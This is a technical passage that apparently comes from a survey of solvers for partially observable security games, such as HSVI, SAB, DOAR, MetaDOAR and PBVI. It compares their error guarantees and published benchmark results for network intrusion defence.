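Modelling the attacker's response may also have little practical benefit. In another test, Jiang and colleagues chose how much of the budget to reserve for listed flaws, once by replay and once by predicting the attacker's reaction. When 30% of organisations adopted the chosen rule, predicting the reaction reduced the loss by only 0.72% of the status-quo loss, less than the 2% the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

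## Methods for larger games and how they compare with HSVI

HSVI runs until its two bounds are close, so its user knows how close the answer is to optimal. But in the lateral movement game, it ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 hosts. Newer methods can handle much larger games, but their users know less about how close the answers are to optimal.

### Solving a game with finitely many beliefs

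Hammar and Alpcan designed SAB (Shapley iteration with aggregated beliefs) for one-sided POSGs, the same kind of game that HSVI solves. SAB replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite set of representative beliefs, usually the grid described earlier, in which every probability is a multiple of 1/ρ. The method

1. treats each representative belief as a state of a smaller game, in which both players can see the state;
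2. calculates the beliefs that could follow each one by Bayes' rule, and moves each result to the nearest representative belief;
3. solves the smaller game by Shapley iteration;
4. fills in the values of all other beliefs by interpolation, which in the basic version means copying the value of the nearest representative belief.

Shapley iteration, the two-player form of value iteration, starts with a guess and repeatedly performs the same kind of backup as HSVI at every representative belief $x$:

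$$(HV)(x)=\max_{\mu_1}\min_{\mu_2}\Big[\hat r(x,\mu_1,\mu_2)+\gamma\sum_{y}\hat p_{xy}(\mu_1,\mu_2)\,V(y)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the players' strategies for the period, $\hat r$ is the expected payoff, and $\hat p_{xy}$ is the probability that the next belief, after rounding, is $y$. Each round requires solving one linear program per representative belief and multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) notes that this is slow when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to a thousandth of its original size can take 688 rounds.

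In the running example, with ρ = 10 and an attacker who always makes an attempt, one quiet period raises the defender's belief from 0 to 0.1, which is on the grid. A second quiet period should raise it to 0.147, but SAB rounds this down to 0.1, so the belief stays at 0.1 however long the quiet lasts.

| Representative beliefs | SAB's estimate of the defender's loss, starting from a clean host |
|---|---|
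| 3 (ρ = 2) | 0.76 |
| 11 (ρ = 10) | 1.43 |
| 21 (ρ = 20) | 1.63 |
| True value | 1.72 |

All three estimates are too optimistic, whereas HSVI's lower bound on the payoff can never be too optimistic. SAB's single estimate can be too high or too low.

### How large the rounding error can be

For the version that copies the nearest value, Hammar and Alpcan prove that

$$|\tilde V(b)-V^*(b)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

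where $\tilde V$ is SAB's estimate and $V^*$ the true value. In this formula ε is not a precision that the user chooses, as it is in HSVI. It is the largest difference in true value between two beliefs that share a representative. Rounding can introduce an error of up to ε in every period, and the discounted errors add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).

In the running example with ρ = 10, ε is 0.157, so the limit is 1.57. The largest actual error is 0.42. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the formula would multiply ε by 100 rather than 10.

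A more serious difficulty is that ε depends on the true values, which the user does not know. The size of the payoffs gives a cruder limit on ε in advance. In the running example, that limit is 1, so the error is at most 10. This adds no information, because the defender cannot lose more than 10 in total anyway. Hammar and Alpcan describe SAB's guarantees as similar to HSVI's, but HSVI's bounds give the user a usable limit on the error after every run.

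### SAB against HSVI

Hammar and Alpcan compared the two methods on three kinds of game, each in four sizes from N = 1 to N = 4:

- In the intrusion game, the state is the number of compromised components, from 0 to N, and the defender can recover them all at once.
- In the pursuit game, a pursuer searches one cell of a 3 × N grid per period and catches an evader who is there with probability 0.5.
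- In the patrolling game, an attacker has to stay undetected at one of N targets for three periods.

The discount factor was 0.99, and each run had a two-hour limit. The table shows the average time each method took to reduce its error to 10 or less.

| Game | SAB | HSVI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 6.9 s | 10.6 s | 35% |
| Pursuit | 35.3 s | 153.9 s | 77% |
| Patrolling | 55.8 s | 321.9 s | 83% |
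| Average | 32.6 s | 162.1 s | 80% |

Hammar and Alpcan describe this as "up to 79%" faster, but 79% is the average, not the maximum. The speedup is smallest in the intrusion game, the only one of the three about computer security. HSVI was slightly more accurate when given enough time, and Hammar and Alpcan recommend it when accuracy matters more than speed.

An error of 10 is a loose target in some of these games. In the intrusion game with one component, the plotted values run from about −24 to −16. Guessing −20 for every belief would give an error of at most 4, so a method can meet the target without capturing how the value depends on the belief. In the largest pursuit game, a pursuer who searches the 12 cells at random expects to earn only about 4 in total, so an error of 10 could be larger than the value. The target is stricter in the larger intrusion games, where the possible losses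 are greater.

The measure of error also puts HSVI at a disadvantage. Hammar and Alpcan define it as the largest error over all beliefs, but HSVI by design skips beliefs that good play from the starting belief would not reach. A defender who starts with a clean network may never need an accurate value for the belief that every component is compromised with probability 0.9. The values treated as true in the comparison also come from HSVI. This is reasonable for games this small, but it makes those values least reliable at the beliefs HSVI skips.

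The games have at most about a dozen states. In its original tests, HSVI solved a pursuit game with 143 states in 9 seconds, using a discount factor of 0.95 and checking only the starting belief. Much of its slowness here therefore probably comes from the higher discount factor and the stricter measure. The experiment is good evidence that SAB finds a rough answer sooner under these conditions. Comparing the gap at the starting belief would show more about which method a defender should use.

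### Five hundred components and a hundred beliefs

Hammar and Alpcan also tried SAB on an intrusion game with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations, which is far too large for HSVI. They chose 100 beliefs from the region where at most one component is compromised, because a regular grid would have 125,751 beliefs even at ρ = 2.

This shortcut suits the game. The attacker can compromise only one component at a time, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and one recovery cleans the whole network. A competent defender will therefore rarely face more than one compromised component, so SAB mainly has to distinguish between none and one. The game also tracks only how many components are compromised, not which ones, so it has just 501 states. The lateral movement game, on a company network of only 52 hosts, had up to about a quadrillion states because it mattered which hosts the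 attacker held. The 500-component result shows how much a well-chosen set of beliefs can achieve, but it is not evidence that SAB could handle 500 different machines.

Hammar and Alpcan had no HSVI solution to compare against, so they estimated exploitability by training new players to beat SAB's strategies. The estimate can be too low, because a trained opponent may miss the best reply. By this measure, SAB found better strategies sooner than neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains a neural network to beat the opponent's average past behaviour. However, SAB had an advantage because the choice of beliefs already specified which situations matter, while the neural networks had to learn this by playing.

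### Splitting the network into single nodes

*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) breaks a large game into many small ones. The attacker can discover and then compromise nodes in a 64-node network. The defender can move a node to another zone of the network, shut it down, revoke access to it, or redirect its traffic to a group of honeypots. Both players see all the alerts, but the attacker does not see which zone a node is in, and the defender does not see which nodes are compromised. The game is therefore one with public signals, like those of Horák and Bošanský.

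With ten possible actions on each node, a player would have 10⁶⁴ combinations to choose from in every period. Hammar and Stadler avoid this in three steps.

1. They divide the network into workflows, groups of nodes that together provide one service. The workflows do not affect each other, so each becomes a separate game.
2. They divide each workflow into single nodes. If a web server relies on an application server that relies on a database, shutting down the database harms all three. The method counts the whole loss, three units instead of one, in the database's own game.
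3. For each node, they separate the choice of action from its timing. Every defensive action removes the attacker from the node, so the defender's belief afterwards is the same whatever it was before. The best action therefore does not depend on the belief, and only the decision when to act does.

The timing problem has a threshold solution, as in the gateway example. Because a node can be undiscovered, discovered or compromised, the threshold is a curve rather than a single number. This result requires that more alerts be stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was very nearly true of the measured alerts.

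Hammar and Stadler prove that the best replies in the node games combine into a best reply in the whole game. They then look for an equilibrium by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a reply to the opponent's average strategy so far and mixes it into its own average. Since the node games are separate, many processors can work on them at once. The theory behind fictitious play assumes exact best replies, but the program learns approximate ones, so there is no bound on how far the final strategies are from equilibrium.

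The decomposition also requires that the attacker's progress on one node not depend on the state of any other. Taking over a web server, for example, cannot make the database behind it easier to reach. The model therefore excludes lateral movement, which is much of what makes intrusions hard to defend against.

The experiments are more realistic than most because Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert probabilities from 10,000 measurements on an emulated network where scripts ran real exploits, and tested the strategies on that network. The learned defence did almost as well there as in simulation, and its estimated exploitability fell to a small value. A simple rule that shut down a node after any alert did worse and worse as the attacker adapted. The network is less varied than one might expect from its 64 nodes, though, because 36 of them are switches, gateways or permanent honeypots.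 Only 11 have a listed weakness.

Neural fictitious self-play made little progress in the same time. As in the 500-component test, it lacked the structure given to the other method, so the comparison shows the value of the decomposition rather than of the learning algorithm. Hammar and Stadler did not compare their method with HSVI.

### Learning whole strategies in a simulator

Two solvers extend the double-oracle method, which Horák used to add honeypot placements and attack paths only when they helped. Each option these solvers add is a complete strategy for the whole game, represented by a trained neural network, and they search for a better option by running another round of training.

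The change weakens the guarantee. Horák's program could prove that no unlisted attack path would do better, but training may miss a better strategy.

*CyGym* introduced the first of these solvers, DOAR, together with the simulator. A player's action may involve many devices at once, so DOAR scores the possible moves on each device separately, picks a promising one for each, and merges them. It can therefore miss attacks that work only in combination, such as one that needs two machines to fail together.

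The main test has 10 devices and imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against American infrastructure. Against the attacker that DOAR trained, the defender lost 14.7 with DOAR's strategy, 38.4 with no defence, and 442.2 with a routine of weekly scans and monthly resets. The routine's loss is so large partly because resets destroy finished work.

In this test, the attacker earned more against DOAR's defence (1,328) than against no defence (1,274). This can happen because the game is not zero-sum, so the defender can gain by getting more work done even when the attacker also gains. In a second version, where the attacker also had an exploit unknown to the defender, DOAR's defence reduced the attacker's payoff from 954 to 612.

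These comparisons show only that neither player would gain by switching to one of a few simple alternatives, though the CyGym paper treats them as confirmation that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the defender's strategy.

Lanier and Vorobeychik later built MetaDOAR for much larger networks. It adds a small neural network that ranks the devices, and lets each player act only on the top-ranked ones. The number of devices a player can act on grows with the logarithm of the network's size, from one in a network of 10 to four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores its evaluations of actions and reuses them in similar situations.

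In a game of 100 periods, a player with a list of four devices per period can single out at most 400 devices, or 4% of a network of 10,000. This may be enough if a few machines matter far more than the rest, but it would leave a defender badly exposed to malware that spreads across the whole network at once.

The table shows the average of the two players' payoffs, divided by the number of devices.

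| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other methods compared | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Lanier and Vorobeychik conclude that MetaDOAR is the strongest method at every size. With 10 devices, its lead is tiny compared with the error margins, which exceed 20. The lead is much clearer with 1,000 devices. All the results come from only two runs per method.

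The larger problem is that a higher average payoff does not mean a better solution. Lanier and Vorobeychik define the game as zero-sum, which means the two players' payoffs should average to zero. The positive averages therefore show that the simulated game was not zero-sum. The average could then rise because the attacker has learned to compromise more machines, which does not help the defender. The average also does not measure how much either player could gain by changing strategy. The results show that MetaDOAR can handle networks of 10,000 devices and that it used about 1.4 GB of memory in the 1,000-device tests, but they do not show how well it protects the devices.

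The bound on the loss from ignoring low-ranked devices has the same form as SAB's, the largest loss from one restricted choice divided by 1 − γ. It does not cover errors from training or from reusing old evaluations, and it relies on the assumption discussed earlier that a player can work out the true state.

### When neither player sees everything

Delage and colleagues' version of HSVI deals directly with beliefs about beliefs. It replaces the belief with an occupancy state, a probability distribution over the hidden state and everything each player may have seen and done so far. Neither player can calculate it during play, because it depends on both players' strategies. But a planner solving the game in advance can calculate the occupancy state that any given pair of strategies leads to. The values of these occupancy states satisfy an equation like Bellman's, so HSVI can bound them.

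The difficulty with occupancy states is their size. In the one-sided version of the running example, a single probability was enough. Suppose instead that the attacker sees whether the host is compromised but not the alerts. After five periods, each player could have any of 4⁵ = 1,024 records of actions and observations, so an occupancy state has to cover about a million pairs of records. After ten periods, it has to cover about a trillion.

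*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) compares this version of HSVI with two other methods. The first, introduced by the
paper, is a form of point-based value iteration (PBVI), which calculates values at a sample of occupancy states and extends them to the rest. The second is CFR+, an algorithm known from poker research that repeatedly adjusts each player's choices towards those that would have done better. Each method had two hours per game.

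The test games are small standard ones, such as matching pennies and pursuit on a grid of up to nine cells. The paper's main results cover 29 combinations of game and planning horizon. Two-sided HSVI finished 6 of them and did not finish any game with a horizon above five. CFR+ finished 15 and usually ran out of memory on the rest. At least one variant of PBVI produced an answer for all 29.

To measure the quality of the answers, Escudie and colleagues calculated how far the first player's strategy falls short of the game's value when the opponent makes the best reply. This shortfall is one player's share of exploitability as defined here, which adds up both players' possible gains. The best variant of PBVI was within 0.04 of the value in most games, but fell short by 6 in one pursuit game with a horizon of four, where another variant fell short by 95. For the longest games, with a horizon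 of ten, calculating the shortfall of PBVI's strategies took too long.

PBVI has an error bound too. For long games, it approaches

$$\frac{4m\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $m$ is the largest possible payoff in one period and δ is the greatest distance between a state that could arise and the nearest one in the sample. The square makes this much weaker than SAB's bound when the discount factor is high. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies 4mδ by 10,000. Escudie and colleagues also warn that using both of their methods for discarding unneeded calculations can invalidate the guarantee.

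A newer method, from *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026), keeps one complete strategy for each player instead of values for many occupancy states. It computes how well each strategy does against its worst-case opponent, finds an improvement at the situations that the current strategies lead to, and mixes the improvement in gradually. The paper reports that the method is competitive with PBVI, HSVI and CFR+ in short games and often gives a better trade-off between running time and exploitability in longer ones. The convergence proof requires exact improvements and enough exploration of other situations.

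*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) extends HSVI in a different way, to games in which one player sees only the output of a neural network. The other player sees the full state, as in Horák's games. The method could suit a defender whose alarms come from a trained malware detector. The games described earlier reduce such a detector to a table of alert probabilities, which leaves out that an attacker may know how to produce inputs that the network misclassifies.

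### Comparing the methods

The sizes in the table below cannot be compared directly, because ten thousand devices in a simulator, 500 interchangeable components and a horizon of seven periods each make a game difficult for a different reason.

| Method | What the players see | Guarantee | Largest test | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSVI | One player sees everything | Strategies within a chosen distance of the best value | 4,656 states | Gap between the bounds |
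| SAB | One player sees everything | Error limit that depends on unknown true values | 500 interchangeable components | Distance from HSVI's values; estimated exploitability in the largest game |
| Recursive decomposition | Both see the alerts; each has private information | Exact best replies on single nodes combine into one for the network | 64 nodes | Estimated exploitability |
| DOAR | Both miss part of the state | None for trained strategies | 10 devices in the main test | Payoffs against simple alternatives |
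| MetaDOAR | Both miss part of the state | Limit on the loss from ignoring devices only | 10,000 devices | Average of both players' payoffs |
| Two-sided HSVI | Both miss part of the state | Strategies within a chosen distance of the best value | Horizon of five, in matching pennies | Shortfall against a best reply |
| PBVI | Both miss part of the state | Error limit that depends on how densely it samples | Horizon of seven with the shortfall measured, ten without | Shortfall against a best reply |

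Escudie and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. It tested the methods on the same games with the same time limit, and its measure of quality does not favour any of them. The results are good evidence that PBVI can handle longer games than two-sided HSVI, but none of the games resembles a computer network. Hammar and Alpcan's comparison also uses the same games for both methods, but its measure penalises HSVI for neglecting beliefs that may never arise.

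The methods tested on the largest networks have not been compared with HSVI on the same game. A fair test could use the lateral movement game with 8 to 10 hosts, where ordinary HSVI still works and the attacker's position matters. If DOAR or SAB came as close to HSVI's results there as Horák's compact beliefs did, we would have more reason to trust them on networks that HSVI cannot handle. Recursive decomposition would probably do poorly in this test because it assumes no lateral movement.

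None of the published tests of these solvers includes a defender who can both place decoys and patch software. Hammar and Stadler's defender can redirect traffic to honeypots but cannot fix a vulnerability. In CyGym, and therefore in the tests of DOAR and MetaDOAR, the defender can upgrade software but has no decoys. Adding fake devices to CyGym may be the simplest way to test both, because its attacker already has to probe the network to learn what is there.
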